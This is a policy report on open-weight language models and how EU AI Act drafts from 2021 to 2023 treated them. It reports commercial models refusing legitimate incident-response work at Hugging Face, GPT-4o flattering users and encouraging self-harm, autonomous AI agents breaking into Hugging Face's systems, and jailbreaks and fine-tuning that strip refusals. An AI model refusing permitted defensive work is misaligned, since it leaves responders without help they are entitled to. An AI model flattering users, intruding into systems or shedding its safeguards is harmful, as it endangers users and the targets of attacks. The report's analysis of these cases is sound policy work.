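# Open-Weight Language Models and the EU AI Act: Whether to Regulate Early and Which Safeguards to Build In

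## What open weights are and why releasing them is a safety question

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the input counts at each step of the calculation. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, suitable hardware and fairly standard software can run the model without further help from the company that trained it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

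The European Union argued over open-weight models while it drafted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024. Publishing a model's weights gives capable AI to people who could never afford to train it, but the developer can then no longer control what they do with it.

### Open-weight and open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, places models on a scale by how much access their developers give. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data,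 and it can change how the model behaves. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published those of R1. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM's weights, data and code under a licence that forbids certain uses. The most open releases include all three without such restrictions.

Open-weight models from Llama onwards are usually not open-source, although people often call them that. An open-source model comes under a licence that allows free use, study, change and sharing, and its developer discloses more than the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch. Llama's licence also doesn't meet the open-source standard. The AI Act has its own legal test, based on the licence and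 what the developer makes public.

The distinction matters less for safety than the dispute over the word suggests, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Restrictive licences also do little to limit what users do. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as a sign of how hard such terms are to enforce.

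### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing the model and platforms could remove it, which would deter casual users, but copies already downloaded would still work.

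A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to supervise its day-to-day use. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had been running a downloaded model, Anthropic could not have seen their conversations or banned their accounts. It could have published a safer version, but only users who wanted that version would have installed it.

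The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals (jailbreaks), and customers with fine-tuning access can sometimes train the refusals away. But the operator of a closed model can respond once it notices, and it can still publish the weights later, whereas publication can't be undone.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard (or "guardrail") is anything in or around a model that helps prevent harmful use. Developers can place safeguards at four points, and releasing the weights affects each one differently.

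| Place | What the developer or host does | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes hazardous material before training | Every copy lacks the missing knowledge, though a user can try to put it back |
| Training | Rewards refusals and other behaviour that human raters prefer | The behaviour ships with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filters around the model | Screens prompts and answers with separate programs | Whoever runs the model can switch the filters off |
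| Hosting | Checks identities, watches for misuse, closes accounts | No effect on downloaded copies |

Only safeguards from the first two rows are part of the released file. Their value depends on tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard once someone has the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. Filtering the training data has an advantage here because nobody can recover knowledge that the model never acquired, but a user can still give the model a document containing the missing information.

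It remains uncertain how well tamper-resistance techniques protect against real attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. According to the report, OpenAI and other large developers have started to use these techniques, but evaluators still have no dependable way to measure how robust the results are.

Developers can also release a model in stages, for example to vetted testers first, then through a hosted service, and only then as weights. All four kinds of safeguard are in place during the early stages, so the developer can find problems while it can still act on them. Publishing the weights removes the filters and hosting controls as completely as an immediate release would.

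### The risks

Critics of open release most often raise the risk of deliberate misuse. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying internet-accessible computers that ran open models through Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. Carrier Management (2026) reported that they found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. They could also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer a model's behaviour, in about a quarter of the models, and they judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That figure measures potential harm rather than actual attacks, and there is no comparable figure for hosted models.

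MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, describes malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team found in July 2025 in emails to government officials. The entry attributes it to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used a language model to write its next commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights are open, but the attackers reached it through Hugging Face's API, where a host could still have cut them off. The case shows hackers choosing an open-weight model for a real operation, but it is weak evidence about the harder problem of copies that nobody hosts.

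Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which this happened with common, harmless datasets. A business that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore end up with one that refuses less, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. Fine-tuning can weaken closed models too, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used closed models' fine-tuning services. However, the host of a closed model can test the versions its customers make and withdraw them.

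The third risk is that products inherit flaws from the models they are built on. If many products rest on a few base models, a bias or security weakness in one model ends up in every product built on it, and each downstream developer has to decide separately whether to install a fix. SentinelOne and Censys did find this kind of concentration, with variants of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and a few others making up a significant portion of the models they observed. Tse and colleagues expect it to cause correlated failures, though they infer this from the structure of the market and cite no actual incident.

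### The benefits

Of the benefits of open weights, outside scrutiny is the most closely tied to safety. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, independent evaluators attacked its guardrails and showed how quickly techniques for bypassing them were developing. When more people examine a model, it becomes more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw. Open weights also help researchers study how models reach their answers. Some of this research requires access to the weights because an API returns only outputs. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

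An incident in July 2026 shows how open weights can help with both privacy and defence. After autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the blocked commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that OpenAI's models had driven the intrusion.

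Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it is not a neutral source, and it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed provider could also exempt vetted security teams from its filters. That would solve the problem of refusals, but the teams would still have to send the credentials outside their own organization.

Competition is the benefit of open weights that industry raised most often with legislators. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let smaller firms start from a model that is already trained. The head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in IEEE Spectrum in early 2024 that without open models a handful of companies would own the building blocks of future digital services. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, counted nearly 150,000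 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98 per cent more than the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues, who report those numbers, add that there are few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models in particular. Companies were still defending open weights in July 2026, when more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them.

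### Marginal risk

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, which is how far releasing a model's weights would raise or lower a given risk compared with closed models and other existing technologies. A model that explains something dangerous adds little danger if any search engine can find an equally good explanation. The marginal risk can also be negative, for instance where a release helps defenders more than attackers.

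The measure can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every release can look acceptable even as the total risk rises substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem and adds that estimating the effect of even a single release is complex.

The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline. Based on 2025 data, the same review puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has since claimed that its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models in certain categories but trails the best of them overall. A short gap means that much the same capability is already on sale, which seems to favour release. However, closed models come with filters, monitoring and accounts that the provider can close, so comparing capabilities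 alone will understate the risk a release adds.

### Two questions for the legislator

The European debate centered on whether the law should set rules for these models before anyone knows what they will be able to do, and which safeguards it can sensibly require, given that the developer loses some of them when the model is released.

Deciding whether to regulate early involves what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma: rules made too early may turn out useless or unnecessary, and rules made too late let the harm happen first. Released weights cannot be recalled, which makes the second mistake harder to repair, so Özcan and colleagues argue against waiting for clear evidence of harm. Stability AI's policy head took the opposite view in IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that no framework existed for deciding whether open models posed a serious and unmitigated risk, and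 that heavy duties would fall on people working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" who could not possibly meet them. More evidence has come in since, but not enough to resolve the dilemma. The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI (UN, 2026) warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities and that governments are making consequential decisions under great uncertainty.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, examines each proposal in committee and votes on amendments. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, agrees on its own version, which normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then work out a single text with the Commission in closed meetings called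 trilogues, and both institutions must formally approve the result before it becomes law. An exemption for open-source models can therefore appear in one institution's draft, be absent from another's and return in a different form after the trilogues, so any claim about how the AI Act treated open models before 2024 needs a date and the name of an institution.

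## The first EU drafts, 2021–2022: rules for general-purpose models before their capabilities were known

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their intended use. A system counted as high-risk if it was part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or an elevator, or if its intended purpose appeared on a list that included biometric identification, critical infrastructure, access to education, and employment. According to *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, the provider of a high-risk system had to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and show that the system was accurate and robust. The provider then had to put the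 system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, and register it in an EU database.

Publishing a language model's weights would have triggered none of these duties, because a language model has no single intended purpose. The duties would have fallen on whichever company later built the model into, for example, a tool for ranking job applicants. The proposal's definition of a provider also covered systems offered free of charge, so anyone who gave away a model built specifically for ranking applicants would have had all of these duties.

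### Slovenia writes the exclusion down

The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromise texts that the other governments discuss. Slovenia presented the first compromise text on the AI Act at the end of November 2021. It contained a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems", the term the drafts of this period used for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Under Article 52a, placing such a system on the market did not in itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who used it for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the provider and took on the duties. The article's last paragraph applied these rules to open-source and other software alike.

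The Slovenian text would therefore have placed no obligations on a publisher of weights, or on OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-3 through an API. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, objected to this in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline of how the drafts treated open models, quotes her at length. Edwards pointed out that a company adapting someone else's model would have to certify it without any right to see the training data or demand changes, while large suppliers such as Google and Microsoft escaped responsibility. Open weights solve part of this problem, because a company that holds the weights can retrain the model itself, but it still cannot document training data that the developer kept secret.

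### France brings general-purpose systems in

France took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in January 2022. Its text of 13 May, *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The new definition covered systems that their providers meant to perform generally applicable functions, such as answering questions, translating, or recognizing speech, however they were released, "including as open source software". Under Article 4a, the duties applied even if the provider released only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to the user, a description that closely fits published model weights.

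The duties applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This was a large change from the Commission's approach, since it replaced the purpose a provider had in mind with the uses other people might find. Almost any capable language model can rank job applicants, so the condition would have excluded very little. A company publishing such a model would have had to:

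- run a risk-management process, apply data-governance standards to the training data, and test for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years;
- carry out its own conformity assessment, with no outside examiner, and monitor the system once it was on the market;
- give other providers the information they needed to build compliant high-risk systems, while protecting trade secrets.

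One of two exemptions freed small and medium-sized enterprises from all of these requirements. It depended on the company's size rather than the model's capability, so a startup could have released a very powerful model without any of the checks, while a large firm would have had to complete all of them for a weak one.

The other exemption, Article 4c, applied to a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith and was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of statistically significant misuse also had to "take all necessary measures to prevent further such misuse". Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can do little more than take down the download page, and Article 4c did not specify whether that would have been enough.

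### The Czech text leaves the detail for later

The Czech presidency kept the French approach in its first draft in the summer of 2022 but changed it in late September. General-purpose systems stayed within the Act, but the selected high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would specify how the requirements applied by adopting implementing acts, detailed rules made once a law is in force. It would first have to carry out a detailed impact assessment and take account of technical feasibility and of developments in the market and the technology. The member states adopted these provisions unchanged as the Council's position in December 2022.

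Under the Council's position, someone publishing a model would have known that the law covered them but not what it required. The October draft still named open-source software in its definition and still exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses. The Council put off deciding what to require, which is a sensible way to legislate for a technology that few people understand yet, but developers have to plan around duties that nobody has written.

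EU governments negotiated their rules for general-purpose AI before most of their citizens had used any. The Council adopted its position just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators.

### The case against early rules

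In August 2022, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticized the Council's drafts in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He argued mainly that rules on publishing a model were redundant, because the Act already applied if a company used an open model for hiring or in a dangerous product. In his view, regulating the release as well would mostly create legal liability for the people least able to bear it.

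Engler was thinking of non-profit projects such as EleutherAI, a group of researchers that had built open versions of large language models since 2020, and BLOOM, a model that supports 46 human languages. More than 900 researchers had worked on BLOOM. They had trained it on a French government supercomputer, which left the project more exposed to EU law. Engler expected big companies to release fewer models as the models became more commercially valuable. If regulation then discouraged the non-profit projects too, outsiders would have to rely on corporate models behind APIs. He listed research that open models had made possible, including studies of bias, of how reliably models write code, and of carbon emissions from training.

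Engler thought open-source developers could face liability because regulators in different member states might read the Act differently, and because a company whose product had caused a disaster might sue the developers whose model it had used. He thought the drafts' exemptions would not help. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers want people to use what they build. The other, Article 4c, required developers to monitor and prevent misuse after release, which Engler called "completely impossible" for open-source developers.

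Engler made Article 4c sound stricter than it was. He wrote that a developer had to "manage to prevent" misuse, but the French text required good faith, and measures only once the developer knew of a pattern of misuse. He also didn't discuss the exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises, though it is unclear whether a loose collaboration of researchers would have counted as an enterprise. Brookings discloses that Google is one of its donors and states that donations do not influence its findings. Engler was arguing against the commercial interest of companies that sell access to closed models, so the donation is little reason to discount his argument.

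The following month, Engler and Andrea Renda of CEPS turned the criticism into a legal proposal to exempt from the Act anyone who posts a complete model for download under an open-source licence. Free access through an API would not qualify, and any professional use of the model would remain regulated. For other general-purpose models, they preferred a voluntary code of conduct. They also wanted the Act to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models available to them only through an API, since a company cannot properly check a model without being able to inspect it. By that reasoning, a downloadable model is the safer component. The argument is good when the danger is an unreliable or biased product, but it does not apply to a user who downloads the model to do harm.

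The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for the opposite policy, had helped to fund the study.

Industry went further and asked legislators to take general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. BSA (2022), a trade association for software companies, and nine other associations argued in a joint statement on 27 September that the proposals would impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI and slow its adoption. They also claimed that open-source developers would have to comply at every phase of development, even if they had put nothing on the market, and that everyone who had contributed code would share the responsibility.

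The French text does not support that claim. It placed the duties on providers, and its recital (the explanatory preamble to a legal text) said they applied before a system goes on the market or into service. A volunteer who had fixed a bug in a model's training code would not clearly have counted as a provider. The associations had a stronger case when they said that the Council had abandoned the risk-based approach, because the phrase "may be used" covers nearly everything.

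Creative Commons, the organization behind the free content licences, made a milder version of the industry argument. It considered duties on the original developers unnecessary because developers who wanted customers with high-risk uses already had a reason to help them comply. This reasoning is plausible for a company selling a model, but someone who gives away weights has no such customers and may never learn who the users are.

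The American government sent its objections in October in an informal position statement, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). It objected that Articles 4a and 4b imposed duties on providers without considering how much control they had over later high-risk uses. The non-paper argued that suppliers might have little idea who was using their system or in what setting, so requiring all of them to follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The government also feared that the duty to share information would expose trade secrets, although the French text had already included a safeguard for them. The non-paper did not discuss open-source models.

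The point about control applies even more strongly to open weights, because their publisher cannot supervise how people use them. This is an argument against duties that arise after release, but a developer can still test a model and document its training data beforehand without knowing anything about its future users.

### The case for early rules

The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose AI since the Commission's first draft (Jones 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*), and it welcomed the French plan as a success. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (Future of Life Institute 2022) gives its reasons, the first of which is that applications can inherit flaws from the underlying model. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example. If nobody corrected such a bias in the model, it could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots,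 and the small companies using the model might discover it only by accident.

The Institute also argued that regulation by intended purpose could not work for systems with abilities their developers hadn't expected. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to process ordinary language, and it turned out to be able to write simple computer programs. OpenAI could not have declared a purpose for that ability before discovering it.

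Another reason the Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default was that companies can apply software in new fields much faster than the EU can pass laws. The Act's own history partly supports this, since legislators took about three years to get from the Commission's proposal to a final text, and any gap they left might take as long to close.

The Future of Life Institute proposed heavier duties than France did in some respects. Providers would have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks after release, and register their systems in an EU database. An independent body would carry out the conformity assessment, whereas France would have let providers assess themselves. The Institute argued that this would save work overall, because one thorough assessment of a base model would spare hundreds of smaller companies from having to assess something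 they had not built. It repeated the argument about shared flaws in a later paper, *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022).

The Institute's May paper never mentions open source. It describes the creators of general-purpose systems as "almost exclusively large multinational companies headquartered in the US or China", and its proposals suit such companies. Ten organizations, including the Institute and the digital-rights groups Access Now and EDRi, addressed open models in a letter to members of the European Parliament on 25 October. In the letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they asked that providers meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "regardless of the means" by which they made a model available. They named the open models BLOOM and Stable Diffusion alongside GPT-3.

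The letter justified these duties by claiming that there were only a handful of providers, all very well resourced. BLOOM fit that description poorly, because it had the use of a public supercomputer but no corporate legal department. The letter also argued that companies using a model generally have no control over it, which is true of an API but much less true of downloaded weights. It addressed this objection by saying that most users would lack the skill to use that control, which was probably right for small businesses in 2022.

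The harms cited in both documents were real but fairly limited: biased output, extremist text, leaked personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told someone to commit suicide. A company running a closed model can at least try to correct all of these. Neither document argued that a dangerous model cannot be recalled, which later became the main argument in the debate over open weights. Engler came closer when he described how little a developer can do after release, but he concluded that the law should not hold developers responsible. That lack of control is at least as good a reason to require developers to test models before release.

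### Exempting open source until someone sells it

The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs tried to separate open-source development from commerce in its opinion on the Act, drafted by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The committee approved the opinion by 17 votes to one on 5 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The opinion was advice to the two committees leading the Parliament's work, whose own draft report from that spring had no amendments on general-purpose AI.

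The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have given providers of general-purpose systems a limited set of duties. Open-source systems would have stayed outside the Act until someone put them into service or offered them in return for payment, including payment for hosting or technical support. Whoever put an open-source system into service would have taken over the provider's obligations. The opinion explained that open-source licences normally leave liability with the user, and it cited Commission research estimating that open-source software adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP.

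The exemption depended on how a developer was paid, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A researcher who posted a model free of charge would have had no obligations. A small company that did the same but earned its income from support contracts, a common business model for open-source software, would have lost the exemption, while a large technology company could have kept it by giving away its weights and earning its money elsewhere.

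Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a brief from the foundation behind the Firefox browser, came out later that autumn and also made the exemption depend on information. It illustrated the problem with a hypothetical company that fine-tunes another firm's hosted model to summarize job applicants' writing samples. The company cannot document the original training data, which it has never seen, and the model's developer cannot test the system properly without knowing how the company will use it. Mozilla therefore wanted the developer to handle design, risk management and a conformity assessment, and the company to test the system in its actual setting and arrange for human oversight.

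This scheme would exempt non-commercial open-source releases if the publisher gave downstream users the information needed for compliance. Many open-weight releases today would fail that condition because their developers don't share the training data. This seems a better test than payment because it requires the publisher to provide something that later users need.

Mozilla also opposed two features of the Council's drafts. It thought that letting providers exclude high-risk uses in their instructions would allow them to avoid responsibility, and it worried that companies with large lobbying budgets would weaken the implementing acts out of public view. Mozilla was less accurate about the Legal Affairs Committee. It said that the committee, like the Czech presidency, would make publishers of open models responsible for all of a provider's obligations, because the committee's definition of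 general-purpose AI included open models and even datasets. This was untrue of models given away for free, which the committee exempted.

Both proposals shift duties from the publisher to whoever uses the model. That can work when the user is a bank or a hospital, which is identifiable and regulated, but a criminal who downloads a model will not comply with duties such as conformity assessment. In 2023 the Parliament narrowed the idea, exempting open-source components but not foundation models.

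### Acting early or waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course fairly cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma".

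Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies that become harder to change. Published weights are an extreme case, because nobody can recall them. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, while the Council was still debating the Act. Its code and weights were free to download, and the model ran on most of the newer consumer hardware. An EU law passed a year later could have regulated companies that used the model, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

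A simple calculation, with invented numbers, helps to show when an early rule is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that someone releases a dangerous model before a later rule would apply, *e* the share of the resulting harm that an early rule would prevent, *H* the size of that harm, and *c* the cost of the rule. The early rule pays if:

*p* × *e* × *H* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the break-even chance, *c* / (*e* × *H*). Suppose the harm would be 50 times the cost of the rule, so that *H* = 50 and *c* = 1.

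| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Calculation | Break-even chance (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (0.5 × 50) | 4% |
| 0.1 | 1 / (0.1 × 50) | 20% |

Someone who puts the chance of a dangerous release at 10 per cent should support the rule that prevents half the harm and oppose the one that prevents a tenth of it. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about a law if they differ on how well they expect it to work.

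The French text's documentation and testing duties could have done some good where a company carelessly used a flawed model to select job applicants, but they would probably have done much less against deliberate misuse. Article 4b focused providers on possible high-risk uses as the Act defined them, and writing malware was not on the list. For that kind of harm *e* was small, so supporters of the text would have needed to believe that *p* was rather high.

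The formula also treats *c* as a single known number. For open models, much of *c* comes from things that never happen, such as a university project that the university's lawyers advise against publishing. The people who bear it are often not the ones the rule protects. The formula also leaves out what a legislature can learn by waiting. A legislature that waits may write a better rule, with a higher *e*, and avoid entrenching a bad one. Waiting can still be a mistake if the dangerous release happens in the meantime.

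*H* should include only marginal risk, and *e* has to account for developers outside the EU, who may still publish a model that Europeans can download. Both corrections weaken the case for an early rule. However, the formula covers only one release, and the possibility of many releases over several years strengthens the case.

The hardest number to supply is *p*, the probability of a dangerous release. Collingridge's point was that nobody knows it early on, and no one in the 2022 debate offered an estimate. A legislator can use the calculation to find how high *p* would have to be to justify regulating early, but not to estimate *p* itself.

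Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The Czech plan applied this advice to regulation, since the Commission can revise an implementing act more easily than Parliament and Council can amend a law. For developers, the same advice would mean releasing a model in stages and checking it most carefully before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. None of the Council's drafts required this. The French text applied the same duties to a hosted service, which its operator could shut down, and to downloadable weights, which the developer could not recall.

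## The European Parliament's 2023 text: exempting open-source components but not foundation models

The Council had fixed its position by December 2022, but the Parliament was still working out its position as ChatGPT became widely known. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that the attention to generative AI had given the clause on general-purpose systems "greater visibility". SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that 12 members of the Parliament published an open letter in April 2023 calling for new rules on a wider range of AI tools.

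Legislators also had a recent leak to consider. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta had planned something like the first step of a staged release, but the leak made it a full release. It is hard to tell how far this influenced the Parliament. Neither the open-source groups' April letter to the Parliament nor the main brief on the other side mentions the leak.

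Two committees adopted the Parliament's draft in May with 771 amendments, by Open Future's count. The full Parliament approved the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

### What the exemption covered

The Parliament's adopted text exempted "free and open-source AI components" from the Act unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. If a volunteer had published a small model for reading X-rays and a company had built it into a medical device, the company would have had all the obligations.

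Three recitals explained the exemption. Under Recital 12a, its purpose was to encourage AI development by small companies, researchers and individuals. Recital 12b stated that developing a component collaboratively, or posting it on an open repository, did not amount to placing it on the market. The activity could still be commercial if the developer charged for the component, sold technical support, made money from other services through a software platform, or used personal data for anything beyond improving the software. Recital 12c exempted developers from having to help the companies that used their components, but encouraged them to publish model cards and data cards, which are short documents describing how a model or dataset was made and what it is good for.

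The exemption still depended partly on whether money was involved, as it had in the Legal Affairs Committee's 2022 opinion. The clause on platforms partly closed a loophole, because a large company that gave away a component to attract customers to its cloud services could now lose the exemption.

The exemption for open-source components, in Article 2(5e), ended with a sentence that excluded foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition set no minimum for size, computing power or number of users, so it covered a small research model as well as GPT-4.

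In Recital 60g, the Parliament explained that it treated these models separately because companies that build on a foundation model have no control over how its developer made it, and because nobody could be sure how such models would evolve. The Parliament saw this uncertainty as a reason to act, though it had led the Council to leave the details for later.

It was unclear whether the rules covered models released for free. Recital 12a listed models among the things people share under open licences, and under Recital 12b, uploading to a repository did not count as placing something on the market, so a developer might conclude that a free upload triggered no duties. *Grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of amendments proposed by Stability AI, which releases such models, pointed out that the binding articles did not support this reading. Article 2 excluded foundation models from the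 exemption, and "putting into service" included any supply of a model to a deployer, meaning anyone who uses it professionally. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so a careful lawyer would probably have told a volunteer group to comply.

### What Article 28b required

Article 28b set out the duties of foundation model developers, which applied whatever the model's licence. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that users of someone else's model had no duties under this article, though they could have others if they used it in a high-risk system.

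*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* gives the most detailed account of what an unfunded group could manage. EleutherAI, a research group, published this policy paper in July 2023 with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. These organizations wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to stress the difficulties. But they went through the article clause by clause, and EleutherAI had trained more than two dozen language models on donated computing time. The table combines their account with an assessment of the duties they did not discuss in detail.

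| Duty, with its paragraph in Article 28b | Could a volunteer group meet it? |
|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks (2a) | Mostly, unless regulators insisted on paid outside auditors |
| Examine the suitability and possible biases of training data (2b) | Yes |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity (2c) | Uncertain, because there was no agreed way to measure them |
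| Measure and log energy and resource use (2d) | No, if a cloud provider owns the computers and keeps the figures |
| Write technical documentation for companies that build on the model (2e) | Yes |
| Run a quality management system (2f) | No, for lack of specialist staff |
| Register the model in an EU database (2g) | Yes for one model, hardly for thousands of versions |
| Keep the documentation for ten years (3) | Doubtful without a permanent organization |
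| For generative models, disclose that content comes from AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and summarize copyrighted training data (4) | Yes, by the groups' own account |

The groups called the quality management system the biggest obstacle. Such a system normally assumes a finished product, whose purpose determines the standards, and staff who know both the law and the technology. The ten-year rule was awkward for informal groups. EleutherAI had been a group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and the paper asks who in such a group would be responsible for the files.

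EleutherAI explained in a blog post that it rented or borrowed its processors and that cloud providers treated some of the required energy figures as proprietary. A small closed developer renting the same machines would have faced the same obstacle, so it had little to do with openness. Legislators could have removed it by requiring cloud providers to report the figures.

The paper also warned, less convincingly, that regulators might read the risk clause as requiring developers to hire outside auditors. Recital 60h named independent evaluators only as one example of an appropriate measure, and the paper itself listed the risk clause among the duties that every foundation model on the market should meet.

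For its Pythia project, EleutherAI had trained 16 models and saved 154 snapshots of each during training, so that researchers could study how a model's abilities develop. Those 2,464 snapshots appeared in the April letter as "nearly 2500 registrations". By July EleutherAI was writing of more than 5,000 versions, without breaking the figure down. Both counts assume that a half-trained snapshot is a separate foundation model. The definition did not rule this out, although a sensible regulator could have accepted one entry for the whole family. The example shows that the drafters had commercial products in mind rather than experiments, but adding one sentence to the text would have fixed the problem.

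The safeguards against illegal content deserved more argument than they got. Pingen, writing for the legal journal *eucrim*, describes a duty to train and design generative models with "adequate safeguards" against such output. This part of the article dealt most directly with what a model would do when used by people other than its developer, yet it contained no test of tamper resistance. A developer could have complied at release by training the model to refuse requests for illegal content, even if a user could later remove that behavior by fine-tuning. EleutherAI's models lacked the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The signatories described them as research artifacts for others to adapt, so it is hard to say what an adequate safeguard in one would have been.

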